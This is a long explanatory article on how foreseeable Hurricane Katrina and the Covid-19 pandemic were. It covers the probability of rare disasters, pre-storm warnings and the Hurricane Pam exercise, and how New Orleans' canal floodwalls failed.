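# Disasters Documented in Advance: Lessons from Hurricane Katrina and Pandemic Preparedness

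## What happened in 2005 and 2020, and what does "foreseeable" mean?

Hurricane Katrina hit the US Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, flooded most of New Orleans and killed well over a thousand people. Covid-19, a respiratory disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019 and spread to nearly every country within months. Official reports, newspapers and preparedness exercises (rehearsals in which officials work through an invented disaster) had described similar disasters years earlier, but governments were unprepared both times. Afterwards, some people called the disasters predictable, while others insisted that nobody could have known. Both groups can cite real evidence, largely because they mean different things by "known".

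### Hurricane Katrina

New Orleans sits between the Mississippi River and Lake Pontchartrain, a broad, shallow lake that opens to the Gulf of Mexico. Part of the city lies below sea level, and the ground is sinking. Levees (earthen embankments) and concrete floodwalls keep the water out, while pumps lift rainwater into canals that drain to the lake.

Katrina formed over the Bahamas on 23 August, crossed southern Florida two days later as a Category 1 hurricane, the weakest class on the Saffir-Simpson wind scale, and then strengthened over the Gulf. *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina* (Knabb, Rhome and Brown, 2023), the National Hurricane Center's official account, puts its peak winds at 150 knots, about 170 miles an hour, on 28 August. That made it a Category 5 storm, the strongest class. It had weakened to Category 3 by the time it reached Buras, Louisiana, early the next morning,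 and most of New Orleans probably felt winds of only Category 1 or 2.

Water did far more harm in the city than wind. A hurricane drives a mound of seawater ashore, called the storm surge, and its height depends on the storm's breadth as well as its strength. Katrina was exceptionally broad. Its surge reached 27.8 feet at Pass Christian, Mississippi, 15 to 19 feet in eastern New Orleans and 10 to 14 feet along the southern shore of the lake. Water flowed over some levees and walls that still stood, which engineers call overtopping, while others gave way, which they call breaching. Harford (2020), in *Why we fail to prepare for disasters*, counts more than 50 breaches. Most happened after overtopping water eroded the landward side, but a design error caused a few walls to fail before the water reached their tops. Within a day or so floodwater covered about 80 percent of the city, up to 20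 feet deep. The last of it was not gone until 11 October, 43 days after landfall.

The official death toll has since come down. The Hurricane Center's first reports gave more than 1,800 deaths, and *Hurricane Katrina*, a page from its parent agency, NOAA, lists 1,844 as of August 2006, including 1,577 in Louisiana. The 2023 revision by Knabb and colleagues gives 1,392, based on later studies of medical logs for more than a thousand victims. Those studies attribute 520 deaths directly to the storm and 565 to indirect causes, most often heart and circulatory disease. Nobody could establish a cause for the other 307. Indirect deaths therefore slightly outnumber direct ones among those with a known cause, and anyone who had expected only drownings would have missed a large share of the deaths.

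### The Covid-19 pandemic

At the end of December 2019, health officials in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. Chinese scientists soon identified a new coronavirus related to the one that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and began calling the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March.

The pandemic's toll is harder to count than a hurricane's. Countries reported 7.0 million Covid-19 deaths to the end of 2023, but a death is reported only if the disease is identified by a test or diagnosis and a registry records it. Of the roughly 61 million people who died of any cause in 2023, only about a third appear in the data sent to WHO with a cause of death. Statisticians therefore also estimate excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier trends. WHO's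 *World health statistics 2026* (2026) puts this at 22.1 million for 2020 to 2023, with a peak of 10.4 million in 2021, when deaths worldwide were 17.9 percent above the expected level. The gap between 7.0 and 22.1 million includes people whom the virus killed without anyone recording it and people who died because the pandemic disrupted care for something else. The excess mortality estimate also depends on a model of what would have happened without the pandemic, so it is less precise than a figure with a decimal place suggests.

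### Hazards, near misses and predictable surprises

Disaster researchers distinguish the hazard, the damaging event itself, from the vulnerability, whatever makes a place or a people easy to harm. In New Orleans the hazard was the storm. The vulnerability included low ground, eroding coastal wetlands, weak floodwalls and, by Harford's account, more than 100,000 residents without a car. In the pandemic the hazard was the virus, and the vulnerability included hospitals with no spare intensive-care beds and thin stocks of masks. The distinction matters for foresight because the two require different knowledge. In 2003, anyone with the authority and equipment to drill could have tested the soil under a floodwall, even though Katrina itself could not yet be studied.

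A near miss is an event that could have been a disaster but, by chance, was not. In September 2004, Hurricane Ivan headed for New Orleans with winds of 140 miles an hour. Officials warned more than a million people to leave, and the roads jammed before the storm turned aside. Harford treats SARS as the equivalent near miss for the Covid-19 pandemic, but the parallel is loose. Ivan tested the evacuation of the same city that flooded eleven months later, whereas SARS was a different virus and barely affected most of the countries that later struggled with Covid-19.

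Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, two business school professors, supplied the best-known label for disasters of this sort in 2003, in an article and then a book. In their definition, which Irons (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise*, quotes, a crisis counts as a predictable surprise if leaders "unquestionably had all the data and insight they needed" to see that it might come, and still took no effective preventive action. The two professors add four typical traits:

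- Leaders know that the problem exists and will not solve itself.
- Members of the organisation can see it getting worse.
- Fixing it costs a good deal now, for a benefit that is uncertain and comes later.
- People tend to keep an arrangement that seems to work, and groups with an interest in it resist change.

Watkins told Harford that the coronavirus pandemic was the ultimate case. Irons is more careful about Katrina, remarking that it does not obviously meet the criteria, though most people would assume so at first glance. That caution seems right, because the definition requires that leaders "unquestionably" had the information, but the information need only reveal the *potential* for a crisis. A mayor who knows that a big hurricane could flood the city meets that requirement without knowing that a particular wall will slide on its foundations. Meeting the definition shows that leaders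 had reason to act, but not how much of the actual disaster they could have described beforehand.

### Three degrees of foresight

Claims that somebody "saw it coming" can mean any of three things:

- Foresight of the kind of event: that a major hurricane will one day strike New Orleans, or that a new respiratory virus will one day spread around the world.
- Foresight of the mechanism: how the event will do its damage, for instance whether water will run over the walls or push them down, or whether people will pass on a virus before they feel ill.
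- Foresight of the time and place: which week, and which stretch of coast or which city.

Different kinds of foreknowledge justify different actions. If officials know only the kind of event, they can still arrange buses for people without cars, or buy masks. Understanding the mechanism lets engineers strengthen the right wall and doctors isolate the right people. To order an evacuation, officials need to know the time and place.

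Officials foresaw the kind of disaster Katrina would be about as well as anyone could, having rehearsed a very similar storm, the fictional Hurricane Pam, at federal and state level the year before. They only partly foresaw the mechanism, because overtopping was a familiar fear but the collapse of walls that the water had not yet topped was much less so. No one could have known the time and place years ahead, but forecasters could predict them days ahead. Knabb and colleagues report that every official forecast from the afternoon of 26 August onward, more than two and a half days before landfall, predicted that the storm would cross the coast of Mississippi or southeastern Louisiana. The forecast issued 48 hours ahead missed the storm's position by 56 nautical miles, against an average error of 138 over the previous decade. Two days was enough time to drive out of the city, but not to rebuild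 a levee. A hurricane watch for the Louisiana coast followed 44 hours before landfall, and about a day ahead the National Hurricane Center was predicting a surge of 18 to 22 feet, locally up to 28, which proved quite accurate.

Experts had long expected a pandemic of some respiratory virus before Covid-19. They foresaw the mechanism less well, because much of the planning assumed influenza. Nobody foresaw that the outbreak would begin in Wuhan in December 2019. The writer Margaret Heffernan, whom Harford interviewed, holds that a pandemic is inherently unpredictable for this reason: "What disease? When? Where?" But some of these questions can be answered sooner than others. Once the virus was spreading, countries further away had a warning similar to a hurricane watch, though much vaguer. In mid-February 2020, more than a month before Britain's first lockdown, the epidemiologist Nathalie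 MacDermott told Harford that containment would probably prove impossible, that more than half the world's population might catch the virus, and that her best guess of the fatality rate was a little under one percent.

Much of the disagreement over predictability comes from switching between these meanings. Nearly every expert foresaw a hurricane flooding New Orleans, but hardly anyone foresaw which canal walls would fail. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more obvious once it is known, makes the switch easy to miss.

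### Why a small annual chance is not a small risk

Foresight of the kind of event often comes as a number, such as "a one percent chance in any year" or "a once-in-a-century event". Such numbers sound like permission to wait. To see why they are not, let *p* be the chance of the event in one year. The chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − *p*. If the years are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

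1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has a 26 percent chance of happening at least once in 30 years, the length of a typical American mortgage. At 2 percent a year, the chance is 45 percent. A once-in-a-century event has a 63 percent chance of happening at least once in a given century, and it may happen twice. Over a four-year term of office, the chance of the 1 percent disaster is just under 4 percent, so an official who ignores the danger will usually finish the term before it happens, while a homeowner in the same city faces about a one in four chance over the life of a mortgage.

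The same arithmetic applies to the flood defences of New Orleans. According to Irons, the federal project that Congress authorised in 1965 aimed to protect the city from the kind of Category 3 hurricane expected once every 200 to 300 years. That implies a 10 to 14 percent chance over 30 years of a storm that reaches the system's design limit.

Estimates of pandemic risk existed before 2020. *Pandemic risk*, an analysis of expected losses from influenza, cites modelling for the insurance industry that put the annual chance of an outbreak on the scale of 1918 at 0.5 to 1.0 percent. It also counts six lesser influenza pandemics since the 1700s, each of which killed between 0.03 and 0.08 percent of the world's population. Covid-19 caused 22.1 million excess deaths, a little under 0.3 percent of the population, making it worse than any of those six but milder than 1918. On those figures, the annual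 chance of a disaster at least as bad as Covid-19 could hardly have been below 0.5 to 1 percent, because that category includes every repeat of 1918.

The most quoted estimate comes from *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021), published during the pandemic. The researchers compiled 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. For the 182 with usable records, they calculated intensity as deaths divided by world population and by duration in years. The intensities fitted a single curve with a "fat tail", meaning that very large epidemics are rarer than large ones, but not drastically so. Doubling the intensity cuts the probability by only about two-fifths. The researchers then combined this curve with the number of epidemics in each year from 2000 to 2019. They estimated that an epidemic at least as intense as Covid-19, which was then killing about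 2.5 million people a year by official counts, was a once-in-59-years event, with a probability of 1.7 percent a year.

Two cautions apply to that figure. First, a popular version of it doesn't match the paper. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, a university news item, gives someone born in 2000 a 38 percent chance of having lived through a pandemic like Covid-19 by now. In the paper, 38 percent is the chance of living through a pandemic eight times as intense (roughly what Covid-19 might have been with no restrictions) over a lifetime of 100 years.

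The other is more serious. In March 2023 the journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. According to the passage reproduced in *What are the odds of dying in the next pandemic?*, an article on Likelier, a website about everyday odds, the code had added together the epidemics of two successive years and treated the sum as one year's. In the model, the chance of a very large epidemic is nearly proportional to the number of epidemics a year, so correcting the double count should reduce the 1.7 percent figure to about 0.85 percent. Likelier's estimate is 0.75 to 1 percent. Both estimates are inferred from the nature of the error, not produced by a corrected model.

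Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, instead simulated many possible outbreaks by computer. They estimated the annual chance of a death toll like Covid-19's at 2 to 3 percent and rejected the phrase "once in a century".

| Estimate | Annual chance | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| *Pandemic risk*: influenza on the scale of 1918 | 0.5–1.0% | 14–26% |
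| Marani and colleagues, as published: intensity of Covid-19 | 1.7% | 40% |
| The same, with the double count roughly undone | about 0.85% | about 23% |
| Madhav and colleagues: death toll of Covid-19 | 2–3% | 45–60% |

The estimates vary widely, partly because "like Covid-19" can be defined in different ways. Marani's group used reported deaths. Excess deaths averaged about 5.5 million a year from 2020 to 2023, and an event of that intensity is rarer on their curve. The formula also simplifies by assuming a constant *p*. In the historical record, the yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold, and Marani and colleagues expect environmental change to raise the rate at which new diseases pass from animals to people, perhaps threefold over the coming decades.

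The disagreement matters less for decisions about preparedness, because these depend on the size of the loss as well as its likelihood. At a probability of 1 percent a year, towards the bottom of the table, a toll of 22.1 million averages 221,000 deaths a year. Nearly all of those deaths would fall in a few years that no formula can predict.

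## What had been written about New Orleans before Katrina?

By August 2005, the city's newspaper, a national science magazine and the files of federal and state agencies all contained descriptions of what a major hurricane could do to New Orleans. Much of this material was right, but some of it was badly wrong, above all the death estimates, so the accurate passages alone are a poor guide to how well people foresaw the disaster.

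### Betsy and Georges

Hurricane Betsy flooded the eastern side of New Orleans in September 1965. NOLA Ready, the city's emergency planning site, lists a federal disaster declaration for the storm dated September 10. Forty years later, people there still compared other storms to it. As Katrina's water rose in St. Bernard Parish, the county just east of the city, a colonel in the sheriff's office told residents to take something into the attic that could cut through the roof. "It's the same scenario as Betsy," he said, according to a newspaper bulletin on the Pulitzer Prizes website.

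Congress authorised the modern levee project the same year. The Army Corps of Engineers, which designed it, had worked out the levee heights by hand (McQuaid and Schleifstein, 2002, *In Harm's Way*). Its engineers combined features of the 1915 and 1947 hurricanes into an imaginary storm with the air pressure of a Category 4 and the winds of a Category 2. Meteorologists now say no such storm could exist. The engineers used this storm and records of real floods to decide that the lakefront levees should hold back water 11.5 feet above sea level, with several feet added for waves.

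Hurricane Georges nearly tested those levees in September 1998. The Category 2 storm turned away and only grazed the city, but it smashed about 70 waterside camps and pushed waves to within a foot of the levee tops. Only 44 percent of New Orleans residents had left, according to a University of New Orleans survey, and some of them took six hours to drive the 80 miles to Baton Rouge. Scientists at Louisiana State University simulated what would have happened if the storm had not turned. *Hurricane Georges Flood Threat to New Orleans*, a graphic of their results, shows the storm coming ashore as a Category 3 and flooding much of Slidell, across the lake, while the lake levees hold. Government agencies used the same model to prepare evacuation plans.

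### A famous ranking without a document

The most often quoted warning is that in 2001 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ranked a New Orleans hurricane among the three most likely catastrophes in the United States, alongside a San Francisco earthquake and a terrorist attack on New York. The usual source is Eric Berger's article in the *Houston Chronicle* of 1 December 2001. In the passage that Irons quotes, Berger dates the ranking to "earlier this year" and does not name a report. Berger also writes that scientists expected a hurricane to strand at least 250,000 people and kill one in ten of them.

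The article spread again after Katrina. David Farber, who ran an internet mailing list, passed on a copy on 2 September 2005 under the heading *It's not as though nobody knew it was coming*. Four days later Farber (2005), in *query on FEMA report from 2001?*, forwarded an appeal from a reader who could not find the original on FEMA's website. The archive contains no reply, and no FEMA document with the ranking seems to be publicly available. FacilitiesNet's *California Uses Katrina as Model for Future Destruction*, a trade-press item, states instead that the agency picked out the three disasters at a training session in August 2001, and if that is right, there may never have been a report.

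Berger wrote eleven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so his account is weak evidence that FEMA had foreseen an attack on New York. But it is good evidence about New Orleans, because it appeared almost four years before Katrina.

FEMA's concern about New Orleans is easier to document than the ranking, but a plan would have been justified whether the city ranked third or sixth. Joe Allbaugh, FEMA's director, told McQuaid and Schleifstein in 2002 that "a half-dozen or so contingencies" around the country worried him greatly and that New Orleans was one. The American Red Cross ranked disasters by expected deaths, with 25,000 to 100,000 in New Orleans, 14,000 in an earthquake on the New Madrid fault in Missouri and 4,500 in a San Francisco earthquake.

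By then the danger was also national news. Scientific American's *Drowning New Orleans* (2001) opens in a room stacked with 10,000 new body bags and describes a surge that would put the city under 20 feet of water. Bill Moyers Journal's television report *The Disappearing Delta* (September 2002) shows a scientist in the French Quarter extending a surveying rod to mark how deep the flood would be.

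### "Washing Away"

The most detailed public warning was "Washing Away", a five-part series by John McQuaid and Mark Schleifstein that the *Times-Picayune*, the city's daily paper, published in June 2002. Schleifstein recalls that he had pressed his editors for years to run something like it, and that one dismissed the proposal as "disaster porn". The series won prizes in 2003 from the American Society of Civil Engineers and the National Hurricane Conference, according to Environmental History's *This Day in History*.

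The reporters also hired an engineer, Lee Butler, to recalculate the chance of water coming over the levees. His results roughly agreed with the Corps's along the lake. On the eastern side, around eastern New Orleans, the Lower Ninth Ward and St. Bernard Parish, the Corps rated the levees against a flood expected once in 200 years, but Butler put the risk at about double that, closer to once in 100 years. The Corps disputed his computer model, saying it exaggerated flood heights where two levees meet at an angle. Butler put the once-a-century water level there at 16.3 feet, before waves, and Katrina's surge in eastern New Orleans reached 15 to 19 feet.

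The series was just as specific about evacuation. The city planned to use transit buses to move the roughly 100,000 residents without cars. Charley Ireland, a retired deputy director of the city's emergency office, counted perhaps 500 buses, including school buses, with about 40 seats each. They could carry about 20,000 people in one trip, a fifth of those without cars. Drivers might also fail to show up. During Hurricane Georges, only five of the 25 bus drivers on the Florida Keys' list reported for work.

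The series gave less warning that the levees might fail. Scientist Joseph Suhayda mainly expected water to pour over the top, and said of a levee failure, "It's not something that's expected." A photo caption in the online edition of *Washing Away* warned that the lake would back up into the drainage canals, giving floodwater "a beeline straight into the heart of the city". The route was correct, but the caption did not suggest that the canal walls might collapse.

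### Five years to arrange an exercise

Meanwhile, Louisiana officials were trying to get a plan written. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's 2006 report on Katrina, traces the effort back to the scare over Hurricane Georges in 1998. In the autumn of 1999, Colonel Michael Brown, a state emergency official (no relation to the Michael Brown who later ran FEMA), brought federal, state and parish staff together to consider what Georges would have done if it had kept coming. They soon concluded that a slow Category 3 storm would be enough to cause a catastrophe. On 14 August 2000, Brown asked FEMA to fund a plan for rescue, evacuation and shelter, but FEMA did not respond.

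Allbaugh visited New Orleans the following spring, said he was surprised that no federal plan existed, and later asked for a proposal. The resulting work plan of August 2001 described 250,000 to 350,000 people stranded and a "possible 5,000 dead" in the city. FEMA paid a contractor $97,000 to gather information, but the project then stalled. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), Sean Fontenot, who led the state's planning, testified that FEMA headquarters told the state in January 2002 that there was no more money. He said an attempt to restart the work after another hurricane that year also failed. According to the Senate chapter, FEMA had also moved staff to homeland security, and the agencies disagreed about the scope of the work.

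In November 2003 John Gordon, a retired general and White House adviser, came for a briefing. Fontenot remembered Gordon being astonished that the plan did not yet exist, and believed Gordon helped free the money. It arrived in March 2004, and the state had to spend it by the end of September.

In April, FEMA officials judged Fontenot's 14-element proposal too costly, and the state dropped six elements, including evacuation before landfall. Dropping evacuation seemed more reasonable then than it does now, because state plans and earlier studies already dealt with it, while hardly anyone had planned for the days after a flood. Madhu Beriwal, whose company IEM ran the exercise, testified that for 20 to 25 years every hurricane exercise in the region had covered only evacuation. She also said that three of the exercise's eight days still went to the period before landfall. But the existing plans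 were weak on evacuating people without cars, as the *Times-Picayune* had pointed out two years earlier.

Emergency planners normally write a plan, train people in it and then test it in an exercise, a cycle that takes two and a half to four and a half years. IEM had 53 days, so the organisers used an exercise about an invented storm, Hurricane Pam, to produce the plan. From 16 to 23 July 2004, more than 300 people from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies, 13 parishes and five volunteer organisations met in Baton Rouge. They worked in groups on rescue, shelter, medical care, housing, schools and debris. The director of FEMA, the governor and the mayor of New Orleans did not take part. One of the designers told Senate staff that the exercise could have produced binding agreements if they had. By 6 August, IEM had a 120-page draft.

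### Did Pam assume that the levees would break?

Later accounts disagree on whether the Hurricane Pam exercise included levee breaches, but the testimony shows that it included only overtopping. Fontenot said he had asked the National Weather Service for a slow Category 3 hurricane "that overtopped the levees". Beriwal said, "We overtopped the levees. We did not breach them." Her written statement to the same hearing, *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal, 2006), lists overtopping for Pam and breaching for Katrina. In September 2005 the Associated Press obtained a 412-page report on the exercise and found no prediction of levee breaks in it.

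Some of the confusion began at the hearing. When asked whether planners knew that a breach was possible, Wayne Fairley of FEMA answered that they had always known a breach or overtopping could flood the city. This was true but had little to do with what was in the Pam scenario. How the water got in hardly mattered to the participants in Pam, who were planning for a city under 10 to 20 feet of water, but it mattered a great deal to anyone responsible for a floodwall. The Corps had tested a wall of this type in the 1980s.

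### Ivan, $15,000 and the buses

Hurricane Ivan narrowly missed New Orleans in September 2004, less than two months after the workshops, and gave planners new evidence about evacuation. Beriwal cites Ivan and Georges to explain the assumption in Pam that most people would stay.

In the same month, FEMA could not find $15,000 for participants' travel, so Louisiana had to postpone a follow-up session. That was about 1 percent of the $1.5 million FEMA had committed to Pam by August 2005. The Senate chapter reasonably adds that Louisiana could have paid it. The delay was shorter than some accounts imply, although work on transport was delayed much longer. Beriwal and Fairley both list a workshop on shelter, housing and medical care at the end of November 2004, which the Senate chapter leaves out.

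After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, Eric Tolbert, then FEMA's head of response, told the agency's director that a hurricane in New Orleans might kill more people, and the director backed further planning. The transport workshop finally took place from 25 to 29 July 2005, a month before Katrina. According to the notes, participants had finished planning how to distribute supplies but were "less than 10% done with transportation planning" for buses and people. Joseph Matthews, the city's emergency chief, said that New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers, the problem the newspaper had raised in 2002.

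The group agreed on a timeline that called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before landfall. A FEMA logistics official at the workshop had suggested 5,000 buses a day. It was also not settled how the federal government would supply its share. Fairley expected the parishes to provide what they could, then the state, then the federal government. Fontenot pointed out that there would normally be no federal disaster declaration 50 hours before landfall, and so no authority to provide federal buses. Jesse St. Amant, emergency director of Plaquemines Parish, had asked at the workshop for a declaration before landfall for this reason.

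### The last three days

McQuaid and Schleifstein reported in 2002 that forecasts made 24 hours ahead missed by an average of about 85 miles, and that planners expected evacuating the region to take 72 to 84 hours. The National Hurricane Center correctly forecast Katrina's landfall area more than two and a half days ahead. That was better warning than the planners had counted on, but still roughly half a day too late for everyone to leave, by their estimate.

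At 9 a.m. on 27 August, FEMA briefing slides showed Katrina's projected path directly over New Orleans and said the storm would exceed Pam's projections, which included 60,000 deaths. That day IEM hurriedly delivered a draft transport plan based on the July workshop. Landfall was less than 50 hours away, so on the workshop's timeline the buses should already have been waiting. A Department of Homeland Security analysis reached the White House Situation Room at 1:47 a.m. on 29 August. It warned of "severe flooding and/or levee breaching" and of a city submerged for weeks or months. St. Amant had never seen it, and told the senators that sharing it "might have been nice".

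The government's top hurricane forecaster also phoned Schleifstein to tell him to prepare for the worst, according to WUWM's *Katrina Marked Turning Point for 'Times-Picayune'* (2007). Schleifstein had already asked his rabbi to put the temple's Torah somewhere safe.

### Pam's predictions against the event

Most of the figures below come from Beriwal's written comparison, and some come from the Senate chapter and the Associated Press. The figures for the death toll and the time taken to drain the city are later and more reliable.

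| | Hurricane Pam | Hurricane Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 61,290 | 1,392 across all states |
| Left before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| Stranded | 200,000–300,000 needing evacuation after landfall | 65,000 to more than 100,000 rescued by boat and helicopter |
| Buses | 600, ready 50 hours ahead (July 2005 timeline) | No level of government arranged them |
| Hospitals | 15% affected, or all 40 "isolated and useless" | All in New Orleans affected; 3 of 29 in the two main parishes fully working after two weeks |
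| Displaced | 1.1 million Louisiana residents | About 1 million people across the Gulf Coast |
| Without electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Draining the city | Pumps crippled for up to six months | 43 days |

Sources give three figures for Pam's projected death toll. The contractor's figure was 61,290, and the 60,000 in FEMA's slides is evidently that number rounded. The Senate chapter, citing state documents, gives 67,000 and does not explain the difference.

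Whichever figure one takes, the Pam projection was far too high. Beriwal attributes this mainly to the evacuation. In the Pam scenario, 36 percent of 1.9 million residents and tourists left. About 1.2 million stayed, and 61,290 deaths is 5 percent of them. In Katrina, by Beriwal's early and unverified estimate, 80 to 90 percent left, so between 190,000 and 380,000 stayed. At the same death rate, between 9,500 and 19,000 would have died, seven to fourteen times the real toll. By this rough calculation, the evacuation explains much of the error, but not all of it. Pam was also a slower storm than Katrina, and its most damaging side crossed the city, whereas Katrina's eye passed to the east. The "possible 5,000 dead" in FEMA's 2001 work plan was much closer, though still too high.

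Other predictions match the outcomes less closely than they appear to. Beriwal, whose company built the scenario, compares a predicted 233,986 collapsed buildings with 250,000 destroyed homes, and a prediction of displaced Louisianans with the number of people displaced along the whole coast. The two hospital predictions probably cover different areas, since the 15 percent refers to 13 parishes and the 40 unusable facilities to "the impacted area". Pam was more accurate about what would go wrong inside hospitals. In the scenario, they were overcrowded and their generators failed before anyone could move the patients. But the workshops never worked out how to evacuate those patients, according to a FEMA email sent on the morning of landfall.

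The report left out some important problems. The Associated Press found nothing in it about looting, and the organisers had left security, communications, and command and control for later workshops. When Katrina hit, communications failed so completely in Plaquemines Parish that three weeks later some people were amazed to learn that St. Amant was alive.

### What the draft plan achieved

Officials used the plan even though it was unfinished. "The Hurricane Pam book was flying everywhere," FEMA's director told Senate staff. IEM employees joined the federal and state operations centres to remind people what they had agreed. According to Beriwal's statement, a federal official guessed that responders used almost 75 percent of the plan to some degree, but that figure is hard to check.

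Several parts of the planning clearly helped. Workshop participants had devised a "lily-pad" method of rescue, in which boat and helicopter crews drop people on the nearest high ground for others to move on, then go straight back for more. They had also planned three medical staging areas. Two opened, and the New Orleans airport became a third. The Louisiana National Guard applied what it had learned about distributing food and water. In Plaquemines Parish, St. Amant had an evacuation guide delivered to every home about a month before the storm.

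Beriwal also claims a small share of the credit for the evacuation, the first that New Orleans had ever made mandatory. She argues that Pam's death toll had frightened officials into acting, but she gives most of the credit to the forecasters and the media.

The rescue method failed at the stage that depended on buses. Crews carried thousands of people to dry ground where there was no food or water, and some waited for days. *New Orleans' delicate balance came apart in storm* (New York Times News Service, 2005) describes as many as 5,000 people waiting in 90-degree heat at an Interstate 10 underpass for buses that never arrived.

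## Had anyone foreseen how the floodwalls would fail?

Most warnings written before Katrina described water pouring over the levees, which is largely how the eastern side of New Orleans flooded. The centre of the city flooded because concrete walls along two drainage canals gave way while the water was still several feet below their tops. Investigators later found records showing that the Army Corps of Engineers had tested a similar wall under load in 1985 and had come close to breaking it.

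The Corps itself convened one of the investigations, the Interagency Performance Evaluation Task Force (IPET), a group of 150 experts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Army Corps Admits Design Flaws in New Orleans Levees*, IPET's draft report of June 2006 attributed 65 percent of the flooding to four major breaches, out of about 50 in all. IPET's engineers also simulated the storm with defences that held, and found that rain and overtopping would still have flooded the city, but only about a third as badly.

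### The canal walls

A storm surge in Lake Pontchartrain can run up the city's three main drainage canals: 17th Street, Orleans Avenue and London Avenue. To keep the water out of the streets, the Corps lined the canals mainly with I-walls. An I-wall is a thin concrete wall fixed to a row of interlocking steel sheets, called sheet piles, driven down through an earthen levee. It has no base, so only the soil around the buried steel holds it upright. The sturdier alternative is a T-wall, which is shaped like an upside-down T and has a broad concrete base that stands on its own piles.

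Rogers, Kemp and colleagues (2015), in *Interaction between the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Orleans Levee*, put the cost of an I-wall at about a third that of a T-wall. A plain earthen levee needs a base about six times as wide as it is high, and there was no room for one along most of the canals. The Corps therefore built T-walls in short stretches, for instance beside bridges, and I-walls nearly everywhere else.

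These walls should have been able to withstand Katrina. The heights below are in feet above a common reference level and come from *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (Woolley and Shabman, 2008), a history the Corps commissioned from two water policy specialists.

| Canal | Still water the designers allowed for | Top of the defences in 2005 | Katrina's surge at the lakefront | Breaches |
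|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th Street | 12.1–13.1 | 12.5–13.5 | 10.8 | 1 |
| Orleans Avenue | 12.0–12.6 | 9.6–14.2 | 11.1 | 0 |
| London Avenue | 12.2–12.4 | 11.0–13.5 | 11.4 | 2 |

A wall panel on the 17th Street Canal began to move at about 6:30 a.m., when the water stood at 7 to 8 feet. By 9 a.m. the wall had failed completely, and the breach grew to 450 feet. The London Avenue walls broke between about 6 and 8 a.m., when the water was more than four feet below the design level. Similar walls on the Orleans Avenue Canal survived, partly because they were unfinished. A low stretch about 100 feet long, near the pumping station, let water spill out and kept the canal's level down.

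### How a wall fails before the water reaches the top

*Why the New Orleans Levees Failed*, a chapter of the Senate's 2006 report on Katrina, explains the collapse at the 17th Street Canal much as IPET's engineers reconstructed it:

1. Rising water pushes the wall towards the houses, and the wall leans, taking the buried steel with it.
2. On the canal side, a gap opens between the steel and the soil.
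3. Water runs down into the gap and presses on the buried steel as well as on the concrete above.
4. The gap also cuts the levee in two, leaving the landward half to resist the whole load. At the 17th Street Canal, that half rested on an unusually weak layer of clay. The clay gave way, and the embankment slid sideways.

The third step matters so much because water pressure increases with depth. Deeper water presses harder, and it also presses on a larger area, so the total sideways force grows with the square of the depth. For a strip of wall one foot wide, with water *h* feet deep and weighing 62.4 pounds per cubic foot, the force in pounds is:

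½ × 62.4 × *h*²

Suppose 8 feet of water stands against the exposed wall and the steel goes down another 16 feet. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements from the canals.

| Illustration | Depth of water against the wall | Depth squared | Force on each foot of wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 8 feet | 64 | about 2,000 pounds |
| Gap open to the bottom of the steel | 24 feet | 576 | about 18,000 pounds |

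The water's sideways force is nine times as great, even though the canal's water level has not risen. The actual increase in load is smaller, because wet soil was already pressing on the buried steel before the gap opened. But a designer who ignores the gap will still underestimate the load and overestimate how much of the levee can resist it.

On the London Avenue Canal, the gap caused damage through seepage. The levees there stood on fine sand, which lets water through far more easily than clay. EMC Consultants' *Peer Review Report London Avenue Canal I-wall Load Test* (2007) describes how a gap can give water an easy path down the face of the wall. Once the water reached the sand, it could push under the levee and weaken the ground on the far side. Water from the eastern breach carried tons of sand into the neighbourhood.

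On the Inner Harbor Navigation Canal, beside the Lower Ninth Ward, I-walls also failed because of erosion from overtopping. Woolley and Shabman, following IPET, attribute all but one of the breaches there to overtopping. The exception opened before the water reached the top of the wall. The Los Angeles Times was too sweeping when it reported that a gap was to blame for all the I-wall breaches.

### The test on Avoca Island

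In the early 1980s the Corps was planning many miles of I-walls in southern Louisiana but knew little about how they behaved under load, because floods had seldom reached the existing ones. Its engineers had argued for years over how deep to drive the steel sheet piles. *E-99 Sheet Pile Wall Field Load Test Report* (Jackson, 1988) describes the experiment they ran to settle the question. The name E-99 comes from the levee contract under which they built the test wall.

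The wall was a 200-foot row of steel sheet piles on Avoca Island, south of Morgan City, in soft clay that the Corps considered close to the worst in its New Orleans district. The engineers deliberately drove the steel only 23 feet into the ground, although their normal rules required 44 feet to hold back 8 feet of water. Starting on 15 July 1985, they raised the water behind the wall to 4, 6, 7 and then about 8 feet, while instruments recorded how far the wall leaned and how much the steel bent.

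By the end, the top of the wall had moved between 4 and 8 inches. Beyond 6 feet of water, some of the movement was permanent. The stress in the steel was about half the allowed limit, so the weakness lay in the ground. Jackson wrote that "failure may have been imminent" as the water approached and passed 8 feet. On 9 September a leak under a rubber seal emptied the enclosure within a few hours. The water was due to be lowered that day anyway, so nobody refilled the enclosure, and the engineers never saw the wall fail.

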